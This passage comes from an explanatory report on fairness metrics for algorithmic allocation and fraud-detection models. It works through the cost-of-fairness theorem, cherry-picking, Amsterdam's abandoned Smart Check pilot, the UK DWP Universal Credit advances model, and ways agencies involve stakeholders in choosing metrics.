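These rules are useful as a fallback, but they treat uninformative scores as a fact about the group. People in need in group B are one-eighth as likely to get a place as people in need in group A, only because the agency keeps worse records on them. A better response is to find out why the scores are uninformative and collect better data. Staff can spot the problem early by comparing the spread of scores in each group.

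### The theory that equality always costs something

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that imposing a fairness constraint nearly always makes a decision rule less effective at its main goal. In its example, a court can detain a fixed share of defendants and wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible. A single risk cut-off does this best. Equalising detention rates or false positive rates requires a separate cut-off for each group, and unless all the cut-offs happen to coincide, the court prevents less crime than it would with a single cut-off. This can happen even when the groups have the same average risk, because one group may have more people at very high or very low risk.

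The cost estimate comes from a new risk model trained on 3,377 defendants in the COMPAS data from Broward County, and it assumes that the court detains 30% of them. With a single risk cut-off for all defendants, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

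| What the court equalises | Share of detainees it would otherwise release | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

The harm here looks much larger than in Los Angeles, and part of the difference is real. To equalise detention rates that start at 40% and 18%, the court has to replace about one in six of the people it detains, and the harm grows faster than the size of the change. The harm also differs in kind, because each swap detains someone the court would have released and releases someone at higher risk.

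Part of the difference comes from using different measures. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report the increase in crimes by people the court releases, which corresponds to the increase in people in need whom a programme misses. In Los Angeles, the number of people missed rises from 18,265 to 18,268, or less than 0.02%, so precision is a better measure for comparing options in such a small programme. A programme that reaches a large share of those in need should report both.

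The theorem and the four-programme study are therefore compatible. The theorem shows that a trade-off exists but not how large it is, and the study found it too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the four programmes it measured. An agency cannot assume that its own trade-off will be equally small, but it can calculate it from past records in the same way.

### Metrics that can reward choosing the wrong people

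Every list so far has selected the highest-scoring people in each group, but some metrics can be met with less loss by selecting differently. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) studies "cherry-picking", in which a model selects someone and passes over a member of the same group who is more likely to have the target outcome.

Equal precision can encourage this. Suppose a programme selects 50 people from group B, of whom 40 are in need, so precision is 80%. In group A precision is 60%, and the agency wants to bring B down to the same level. If it continued down B's list, and each of the next people had a 50% chance of being in need, it would have to add 100 people. Alternatively, it could add 17 people who are certain not to be in need, since 40 out of 67 is also about 60%. An agency with few places to spare, or a computer program designed to satisfy the metric using the fewest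 places, would choose the 17.

Favier and Calders prove that equal selection rates, equal recall and equal false positive rates never require cherry-picking, because at least one of the best solutions always follows the order of the scores within every group. They also prove that under equal precision, in some populations and for some aims, every best solution involves cherry-picking. Equal false discovery rates have the same problem. This is another reason to prefer recall in an assistive programme, and a reason for caution in punitive programmes that compare groups by how often their checks prove mistaken.

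A similar problem can arise when an agency measures fairness by the average benefit to each group, as in the simulated treatment that Wilms and Heitz used. Their proof provides a way to check for it. Let g be the value of selection to a person in need and h its value to anyone else, both compared with not being selected. Selection leaves a person neither better nor worse off on average when their probability of being in need is

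−h ÷ (g − h).

For a treatment worth 1 to patients with the disease and −1 to everyone else, the break-even point is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. When the break-even point falls between 0% and 100%, selection helps some people and harms others, and the best compromise may select the people least likely to benefit in one of the groups. In Los Angeles, a plan that goes unused does the person no harm, so h is zero and the break-even point is 0%. Selection therefore never leaves anyone worse off on average, so the office has no reason to pass over people with higher scores.

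An agency can prevent cherry-picking by requiring that, within each group, nobody gets a place ahead of a person with a higher score. This may make parity harder or impossible to achieve. If so, the agency should reconsider the metric before it relaxes the rule, because achieving parity by deliberately choosing people who do not need help makes nobody in that group better off.

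## When selection is a burden: welfare fraud checks in Amsterdam and the UK

In a punitive programme, mistakes mainly harm people whom the agency checks without good reason. Amsterdam and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) both built models to flag suspicious benefit applications, but they judged fairness by different metrics. Amsterdam abandoned its model after a short pilot, while DWP still uses its own.

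| | Amsterdam | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Smart Check | Universal Credit advances model |
| What people apply for | Welfare benefits | An advance on their first Universal Credit payment |
| Target | The application is worth investigating | The request is fraudulent |
| What selection can bring | Demands for bank statements, interviews, home visits | A caseworker's review before payment |
| Scale | Nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot | Almost a million requests a year |
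| Test of fairness | Equal false positive share | Referral rates and precision that differ in the same direction |

### Why Amsterdam chose false positive share

Amsterdam's caseworkers screen each application and send the suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening so that the city would investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

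The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model from the city and wrote tests for it. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the tests themselves and returned the totals for each group.

Amsterdam considered how an unjustified investigation affects people and decided to spread that burden evenly across groups. It therefore compared groups by false positive share (the share of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged). It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric was more about the efficiency of the model's predictions than about their overall effect on vulnerable groups.

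The first model gave the following results.

| Metric | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 34.6% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | 1.70 |

Three of the four metrics indicate that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. Only the false discovery rate indicates the opposite, because the model was more often wrong about the Dutch applicants it flagged. It flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.53 times as often as Dutch applicants, and those flags were wrong 0.84 times as often. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.29, the ratio of the false positive shares.

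The metric also determined which way the city would try to correct the model. To equalise false positive shares, it had to flag fewer non-Dutch applicants or more Dutch ones. To equalise false discovery rates, it would probably have had to flag more non-Dutch applicants, going further down their ranking until a larger share of those flags were mistaken.

False positive share has a practical advantage over the false positive rate. An agency can calculate it from the results of its checks and the size of each group, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people it did not check had done nothing wrong. The two are linked by

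false positive rate = false positive share ÷ (1 − base rate).

The false positive share and the false positive rate are almost the same when few people have the target outcome. If two groups had base rates of 5% and 10%, equal false positive shares would leave their false positive rates only 6% apart. But the figures for Smart Check's first model imply base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. At those rates, equal false positive shares would leave a blameless non-Dutch applicant 31% more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one.

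These base rates are far higher than the roughly 7% of people caseworkers normally flagged, so the cases behind these figures were very different from an ordinary month's applications.

### Reweighting and the pilot

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Its 15 inputs did not include nationality or sex, and the developers had tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes.

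The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found the opposite bias. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. Suppose 60 of the 100 non-Western applicants in the training data and 40 of the 100 Western applicants were worth investigating. The usual weighting formula makes the weighted proportions equal.

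| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat characteristics associated with nationality as signs of risk, which pushes it towards equal selection rates. The weights are not based on wrongful flags, so the city had to test whether false positive shares would become equal too.

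They nearly did on the test data. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city stated in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The city then used the model on live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations mostly rose, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers did the screening.

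The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's figures have weaknesses, since the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results when it ran the tests. But when the numbers are small, a model can show an apparent disparity and the analysis can still be inconclusive. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. The ratio would be about 1.22, as in the pilot, but its 95% interval would run from 0.93 to 1.62, so the difference could be due to chance.

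### What the metric caused and what it did not

Several things went wrong in Amsterdam, and the choice of metric explains only some of them.

| Problem | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The gap in false discovery rates grew after reweighting | The metric, given the difference in base rates |
| The gap between parents and other applicants grew | Reweighting by nationality without checking parents |
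| The model flagged too many people | The training data and the cut-off |
| The bias changed direction in the pilot | Unknown; perhaps chance or a change in the mix of cases |

The first problem was predictable. Non-Dutch applicants already had the lower false discovery rate. When the model flagged fewer of them, those it still flagged tended to be the stronger suspects, so their rate fell further below that of Dutch applicants. A city can accept this if it has decided that the false discovery rate is the wrong measure.

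The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened the gap. The city later said it had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. The incompatibility theorems rule out equality on several metrics at once, but they do not imply that helping one group must hurt another, so Lighthouse goes too far in calling such trade-offs between groups unavoidable. The city could have checked for bias against parents as well and looked for weights that did not harm them.

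Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The city would have struggled to detect such discrimination in a pilot of 1,600 applications.

The excess of flags came from the training data. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers had already picked out the people investigated as suspicious, so the model learned to tell suspects apart rather than to pick suspects from all applicants. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had misjudged some groups more than others, the model could have learned the same mistakes.

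Amsterdam did not select a fixed number of people. It flagged everyone with a score above 0.56, so scores that were too high led directly to more investigations. A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44 = 1.27. In the training data, the odds that a case was worth investigating were about 1. If 7% of live applications are worth investigating, the odds there are 0.07 ÷ 0.93 = 0.075. If nothing else differs, the true odds for a live applicant at the cut-off are

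1.27 × 0.075 ÷ 1 = 0.096,

which is a probability of about 9%. To flag only people with at least an even chance of being worth investigating, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.93. The 7% is the share whom caseworkers flagged, not the true share, so these figures are only a guide. They do support Lighthouse's view that a higher cut-off would have dealt with the excess.

A higher cut-off might not have fixed the reversal. The city had equalised false positive shares at one cut-off on one set of cases, and the result was not guaranteed to hold for another set. Another metric would have had the same weakness. The city could have tested the reweighted model on several later periods before the pilot, as the researchers in Johnson County did with their lists.

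### The decision to stop

In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project since March 2022. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. This objection would stand even if every group had the same false positive share, because a burden can be shared equally and still be unjustified.

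Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. The city had little basis for comparing the two methods because, according to Lighthouse, the Smart Check model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If the city had left a random half of applications with caseworkers, it could have learned which method wrongly flagged fewer people and how each distributed its mistakes among applicants. Stopping the pilot was still reasonable, since the model had not clearly met either of its main goals.

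### The UK's pair of ratios

People who apply for Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Claimants once had to attend a face-to-face appointment before they received an advance. Since May 2022 DWP has used a model to score requests for fraud risk, and a caseworker reviews the high-risk ones before deciding whether to pay.

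DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) uses two ratios to compare each group with the group that made the most requests. The first is the ratio of their referral rates (selection rates), the share of each group's requests that the model refers to a caseworker. The second is the ratio of their rates of correct referral (precision), the share of each group's referred requests that the caseworker refuses.

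DWP treats a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as too close to equality to matter much, and calls anything outside that range "notable". The lower limit comes from the American four-fifths rule, and the upper limit is 1 ÷ 0.80. DWP also tests whether each difference is statistically significant, although with so many requests even a trivial difference can be.

DWP checks whether the two ratios are consistent, and does not count a notable ratio against the model by itself. If the model refers one group more often and its referrals from that group are also more often correct, DWP takes this as a sign of a "good" outcome, reasoning that the model has found more fraud where there is more of it. If the ratios move in different directions, DWP investigates further.

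| Group | Comparator | Referral | Correct referral | DWP's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
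| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals. The figure of 49.24 is for people aged 66 and over, who made only 0.1% of the requests because most people that age cannot claim Universal Credit. DWP cannot have referred more than 100% of this group's requests, so the figure also implies a referral rate of at most about 2% for requests from people aged 35 to 44.

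Age is the only legally protected characteristic in the table. Claimants can answer optional questions about others, such as ethnicity, but DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, not counting those who choose "prefer not to say". Among the people the model referred, the response rate was below 70%. The rule guards against misleading results from a minority of respondents, but it means DWP does not know whether the model refers one ethnic group more than another. DWP warns against treating nationality, couple status or reported illness as substitutes for protected characteristics.

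### Testing the rule with false positive share

DWP's ratios are enough to estimate how the burden of wrongful referrals compares between groups. Write p for the comparator's precision. A group's wrongful referrals per applicant, divided by the comparator's, are

referral ratio × (1 − correct referral ratio × p) ÷ (1 − p).

This is the ratio of the two false positive shares. DWP published only ratios, not the underlying rates, so p has to be assumed, but DWP's other figures allow a rough estimate. DWP puts fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion it paid in advances, or 7.5%, and finds the model 2.9 times as effective as a random sample. If the share of requests involving fraud or error is similar to the share of money, the model's precision is at most about 22%. The next table uses 20%, and 50% for comparison.

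| Group | Ratio of wrongful referrals if p is 20% | If p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| Aged 55–65 | 3.09 | 3.98 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Couples | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| Reported an illness | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its referrals of them are no more likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals therefore face at least 2.27 times as many wrongful referrals per applicant, whatever p is. DWP did identify this group as needing attention, but its rule works less well for some of the groups that passed.

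People aged 16 to 24 bear more wrongful referrals than those aged 35 to 44 unless more than 66% of the older group's referrals are correct. If only 20% are correct, the younger group bears 58% more, which is well outside DWP's own band. The finding of consistency also depends on which age group is used for comparison. Compared with people aged 25 to 34, the youngest group has a referral ratio of 1.67 ÷ 1.13 = 1.48 and a correct referral ratio of 1.21 ÷ 1.22 = 0.99, the same pattern that led DWP to act on nationality.

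Couples face more wrongful referrals than single claimants if more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals are correct. On the rough estimate above, the two groups probably face a similar number. But the rule makes it hard to see how poorly the model works for couples. Since precision cannot exceed 100% for single claimants, it cannot exceed 24% for couples, so at least 76% of the couples referred have their requests approved. If precision is 20% for single claimants, it is under 5% for couples, and the model refers about 20 couples wrongly for each one it refers correctly. DWP counts this as a good outcome because the model also refers couples slightly less often.

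Precision among referred requests does not measure how common fraud is in a group. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 requests, and 500 in each group are fraudulent.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Requests referred | 200 | 400 |
| Correct referrals | 40 | 100 |
| Precision | 20% | 25% |
| Wrongful referrals | 160 | 300 |

Compared with X, group Y has a referral ratio of 2 and a correct referral ratio of 1.25. Both are above 1, so the result passes the rule, even though fraud is equally common in the two groups and members of Y receive nearly twice as many wrongful referrals.

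Amsterdam's first model would also have passed. Non-Dutch applicants had a referral ratio of 1.53. Their correct referral ratio was 1.10, since precision was 66.7% for them and 60.4% for Dutch applicants. But Amsterdam regarded the same results as bias serious enough to stop the project if the city could not correct it.

DWP already collects data it could use for a better test. It sends caseworkers a control sample that mixes randomly chosen requests the model scored as low risk with randomly chosen high-risk ones. DWP says it combines them "in equal proportions", which presumably means it takes the same fraction of each, because the model could not be 2.9 times as effective as a sample that was half high-risk. With enough cases, DWP could use the low-risk requests to estimate how much fraud the model misses in each group, and from that each group's base rate and false positive rate. DWP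 uses the control sample to monitor missed fraud overall, and could publish the results by group.

Here too, equalising false positive share by nationality would mean catching fewer refused requests. DWP would have to cut referrals of non-UK nationals by more than half, and the model currently finds about 2.2 times as many refused requests per applicant among them as among UK nationals (2.27 × 0.97). An agency should know how much fraud it would miss before it decides, but the prospect of missing fraud does not reduce the extra burden that current referrals place on genuine applicants.

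### When a refusal counts as fraud

All these calculations count a referral as correct if the caseworker refused to pay, which is DWP's definition. If a caseworker wrongly refuses a genuine claimant, they count this as fraud the model found.

This matters most for the comparison by nationality. Suppose the model refers 100 UK nationals and 100 non-UK nationals, and caseworkers refuse 20 in each group, so precision appears to be 20% for both. If all 20 refusals of UK nationals were right but 8 of the refusals of non-UK nationals were wrong, true precision is 20% for UK nationals and 12% for non-UK nationals, and the model wrongly referred 88 non-UK nationals instead of 80.

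DWP does not tell caseworkers the risk score or that a request came from the model, and it mixes in low-risk cases. This should stop them from simply trusting the model, but it does not prevent bias based on what they can see in the claim. DWP also states in a transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, that it bases the model's target on the outcomes of past advances. If those outcomes include biased refusals, the model may learn to refer similar people, and caseworkers may go on refusing them. To check whether refusals are biased, DWP could have a second team reassess a random sample of refused requests without seeing the first decision or the claimant's nationality.

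### DWP's defence and the critics' case

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It points out that a person makes every decision, that a refused claimant can apply again, and that a refusal does not end the claimant's main Universal Credit claim. When a caseworker approves a high-risk request, the median delay is one day. DWP also argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high referral rate for a group does not mean that its members commit more fraud. It says that it would have to check many more people without the model.

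The last point is strong. Requiring every claimant to attend an appointment makes the burden equal but much larger, and equality alone is a poor reason to return to that. The point about fraudsters may explain a disparity, but a genuine applicant who resembles their invented identities still has to undergo the check. The median delay is reassuring about most people whose requests DWP approves, but it doesn't reflect much longer waits or wrongful refusals by caseworkers. Those may be the most serious harms for people who need an advance to pay their bills.

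Critics question whether the benefits justify the checks. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP's most senior official told Parliament in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that caseworkers then refused. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* gives an estimate of £4.4 million. DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the figures raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. The DWP official had also argued in the letter that wider improvements to the department's controls had indirectly prevented much more fraud.

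Critics also object to secrecy and missing data. An earlier internal analysis, released only through a freedom of information request, found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP agreed to publish its analysis (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). Amnesty International says DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination by race or sex. Big Brother Watch calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*).

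That demand would be hard to apply literally, since the caseworkers or random checks that replaced a model could also produce unexplained disparities. It is more persuasive for the age groups and for non-UK nationals, because DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as it expected for them.

### Retraining and the checks in 2026

DWP decided to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and promised to repeat the analysis afterwards. Retraining will not necessarily reduce the burden on these groups, because DWP aims to make the two ratios more consistent. It could do this for non-UK nationals by raising precision slightly while still referring them more than twice as often, which would hardly change the false positive share.

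In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry without further action. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information from DWP assured the IMA that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. This is limited reassurance, because Smart Check did not use nationality either, and its first version flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Only a comparison of results across nationalities can show whether other inputs have the same effect.

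In July 2026, DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) in September. The following month, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and for the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. In its answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP gave no rates and said it did not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The advances model refers requests to a caseworker for review, so the answer depends on whether that review counts as an investigation. This distinction matters less to a claimant waiting for money than the chance of being wrongly stopped.

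DWP is testing another model, which helps choose existing Universal Credit claims for review (IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026)). Staff will still make the decisions. These reviews require people to send in documents, and Big Brother Watch expects more than two million claimants to go through one by the end of the decade. DWP can't use a one-day delay to estimate the harm of a wrongful selection here, so it would need to assess the consequences separately and compare how many people in each group go through a review that finds nothing wrong.

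## Make the choice: who decides and what is recorded

Amsterdam and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions would have judged the same fraud model differently because they disagreed about how much extra burden on one group is acceptable in return for finding more fraud. More calculation could not have settled that disagreement. Rodolfa and colleagues take the same view of the options they gave the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, calling the choice "fundamentally one of policy and judgment".

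Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, draws on the political theorist Jon Elster to describe different principles that institutions have long used to ration scarce resources. Organs from deceased donors usually go to the sickest patients, some selective schools take the pupils who will do best afterwards, and battlefield medics treat the people whom treatment will help most. With good enough data, an analyst could list 150 people under each principle but could not tell from the data which principle to follow. Das notes that transplanting less sick patients earlier might produce better results overall. Societies still tend to put the sickest first, partly because people would otherwise feel they could be abandoned.

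### What different people can contribute

Several kinds of people know things that bear on the choice, and each could go wrong by deciding alone.

| | What they know | What can go wrong if they decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | How each option would change the list, and how uncertain the figures are | They may prefer whatever is easiest to measure |
| Officials | The programme's purpose, budget and legal limits | They may treat wasted money as unfairness, like the administrator in the diabetes example |
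| Caseworkers | What happens to people after selection, and where the records are wrong | They may not notice their own bias, as Amsterdam found |
| Affected people | What help, a mistake or a delay does to someone's life | Those who take part may differ from those who don't |

Officials should make the final decision, because the public can hold them to account for it. The others can change what officials choose between.

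Involving more people does not guarantee a fair result. Das gives the example of a Seattle committee that decided who would get kidney dialysis in the 1960s. It relied heavily on "social worth", which in practice favoured people with higher economic status and reflected the members' own values. An agency can reduce this risk by ruling out some grounds for priority before it consults anyone, and by asking people for their reasons as well as their votes.

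### How Los Angeles decided

Data scientists from the University of Chicago and policymakers from the City Attorney's Office held a series of detailed conversations about what each metric meant, the limits of the data, the available resources, and the goals of both the diversion unit and the project. The unit's director, Jamie Larson, co-wrote the paper.

Repeated talks suit this kind of decision because officials can rarely state all their preferences at the start. They can't easily judge whether equal recall is worthwhile before they know that it would require 68 more plans or a loss of two percentage points of precision.

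Rodolfa and colleagues mention only analysts and policymakers in their account of these talks. Defendants could have helped examine the project's assumptions that a plan would benefit them and that being on the list would carry little stigma.

In 2020 the office was implementing the system internally and exploring how to use the model in its daily work. There appears to be no public record of which option it chose or whether staff ever prepared plans from the model's list.

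LA DOOR, another of the unit's projects, is better documented. It takes social services to people at risk of returning on a new misdemeanour, and finds them by going to particular places, whereas the model ranks individuals. Labriola, Sobol and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and Outcome Evaluation of LA DOOR*, describe outreach teams that visited a different one of five "hotspots" each weekday and approached anyone they thought might be interested. The programme enrolled 1,102 people between January 2020 and February 2023. A grant document from the Los Angeles Mayor's Office (2022) set a target of at least 850 participants for 2023 to 2026, and the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office (2024) was still reporting on the programme to the city council that April.

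LA DOOR was already running when the Chicago team wrote its paper, so it did not replace the model. The unit has since used LA DOOR to ask clients for their views, and in autumn 2022, 103 clients completed a survey and 39 took part in focus groups. Labriola and colleagues warn that these clients were probably more engaged and happier with the programme than others. The researchers also had no data on service needs for 20% of clients and could not get official police records in time. The office would need better records to test whether its diversion plans work, and work equally well for every group.

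### A workshop in three rounds

An agency can also give the conversation a fixed structure. In 2023, Ghani and colleagues ran a workshop of just over three hours at a public policy conference, with three rounds of about 40 minutes each. Participants began by listing everyone with a stake in a programme, what each would want from it, and how each would see a decision to put efficiency or fairness first. They then filled in the table of consequences from each stakeholder's position, and chose metrics only in the last round.

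This order discourages people from arguing for a metric before they have said whom it should protect. It also brings disagreements into the open, like the one between administrator and patient over diabetes screening. But the workshop has no rule for settling them, and a policy researcher playing a patient is a poor substitute for a real one. An agency that uses this format should invite people who have been through the programme and record any disagreement that remains.

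### The Los Angeles housing triage project

Los Angeles involved affected people much more when it reviewed the VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire used to produce its housing scores. The CESTTRR team's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* describes the 2020–2023 project. University researchers worked with a community advisory board of 20 people, nearly three-quarters of whom had experienced homelessness. A planning group of about 15 people represented the homelessness agency, the county mental health department, funders and others.

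Besides influencing the questions, the two groups helped the researchers define the target, vulnerability, as the risk of "adverse events" that county records could capture, such as jail, hospital stays, psychiatric holds and death. The VI-SPDAT predicted these events little better than a random guess. It also tended to score Black and Latino people lower than white people, even when they were more likely to suffer an adverse event.

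The researchers then looked for a shorter questionnaire that was more accurate and less biased. Community members thought an early version was too short and left out important subjects, so the researchers revised it. Board members rewrote questions they found unclear or distressing, voted on the wording and tested it in role-plays.

The final version has 19 questions instead of 35. It improved a measure of accuracy by 11% and reduced a measure of bias from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black people and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino people. In a pilot, 49 clients and 18 case managers responded well to it. However, the researchers calculated the improvements from answers to the old questions. They expect people to answer the new ones more openly, so the score may perform differently in use. Although the community helped to choose the target, it still needs scrutiny because jail records partly reflect policing.

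The CESTTRR team made six recommendations:

- Adopt the shorter questionnaire.
- Ask the questions in private where possible, and never at a first meeting.
- Adopt the new scoring system.
- Give priority to people with higher scores, without a cut-off that makes others ineligible.
- Use other information to decide which kind of housing suits each person.
- In other cities, repeat the process with local people instead of copying the result.

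The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority had adopted little of this by February 2024, according to The Markup, a news organisation whose own investigation had found similar bias. The authority still used the old questionnaire for permanent housing and had given no launch date for the new one. It had stopped requiring scores for interim housing and time-limited subsidies, and had given the score less weight, so anyone who scored at least 8 out of 17 could get priority, depending on other factors.

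That change makes differences between high scores matter less, but it does not help people whom a biased score places below 8. The CESTTRR team had warned that a single cut-off cannot prevent bias in who gets housing. Three years of consultation had produced a better tool but no commitment to use it. Before an agency asks people for this much work, it should tell them which decisions they can change and when it will respond.

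### An experiment on guided choices

Guidance can change which metric people choose, as Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) found in a laboratory experiment in Zurich in March 2024. The 109 participants had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and an average age of 23. They imagined an employment agency that uses a model to decide which Black and white job seekers get coaching. Only some of the job seekers could find work with coaching, and none could without it.

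About half the participants chose one of four metrics without guidance. The others answered two questions based on the framework of benefits and claims that Hertweck helped to develop. They first decided who benefits: everyone coached, only people who then find work, or everyone the model classifies correctly. They then decided whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find work if coached. The two answers determined the metric.

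| Metric | Unguided choices (54 people) | Guided choices (55 people) | Expected if 55 people answered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group classified correctly | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Selection rate | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Recall | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Share of the group coached and then in work | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Guidance clearly changed the choices, but the layout of the questions could explain the change. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to recall, because anyone who compared only people who would find work got recall, whatever they had said about benefits. Random answers would have produced almost the same totals. Kandul and colleagues emphasise that the number of people choosing the last metric rose from 4 to 10, and report a z-score of 3.28. The counts give a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

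The guided participants also remained divided on the main moral question, though the framework helped them state their disagreement. Of the 55, 31 compared only people who would find work, and 24 thought all job seekers had an equal claim to coaching.

Afterwards, participants calculated the gap between Black and white job seekers on their chosen metric, and all rated the fairness of the same allocation from 1 to 7. Those who had chosen the share classified correctly found a gap of 5 percentage points and gave an average rating of 4.2. Those who had chosen the share coached and then in work found a gap of 23 points and gave an average of 2.5. The two sets of participants may have differed in other ways, since they chose their own metrics, but an agency could plausibly make a programme look fairer by steering people towards a metric with a small gap.

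About 65% of the unguided participants expected their own choice to be the most popular, though no metric received more than 19 of the 54 votes. Officials may overestimate agreement in the same way, which is a good reason to ask people. An agency that uses a questionnaire should count how many sequences of answers lead to each metric, and try more than one version before relying on the results.

### Choosing between outcomes instead of metrics

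In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) propose showing people the likely results of several policies, asking which they prefer, and calculating the policy that best fits those preferences. This would replace asking people to choose a parity metric.

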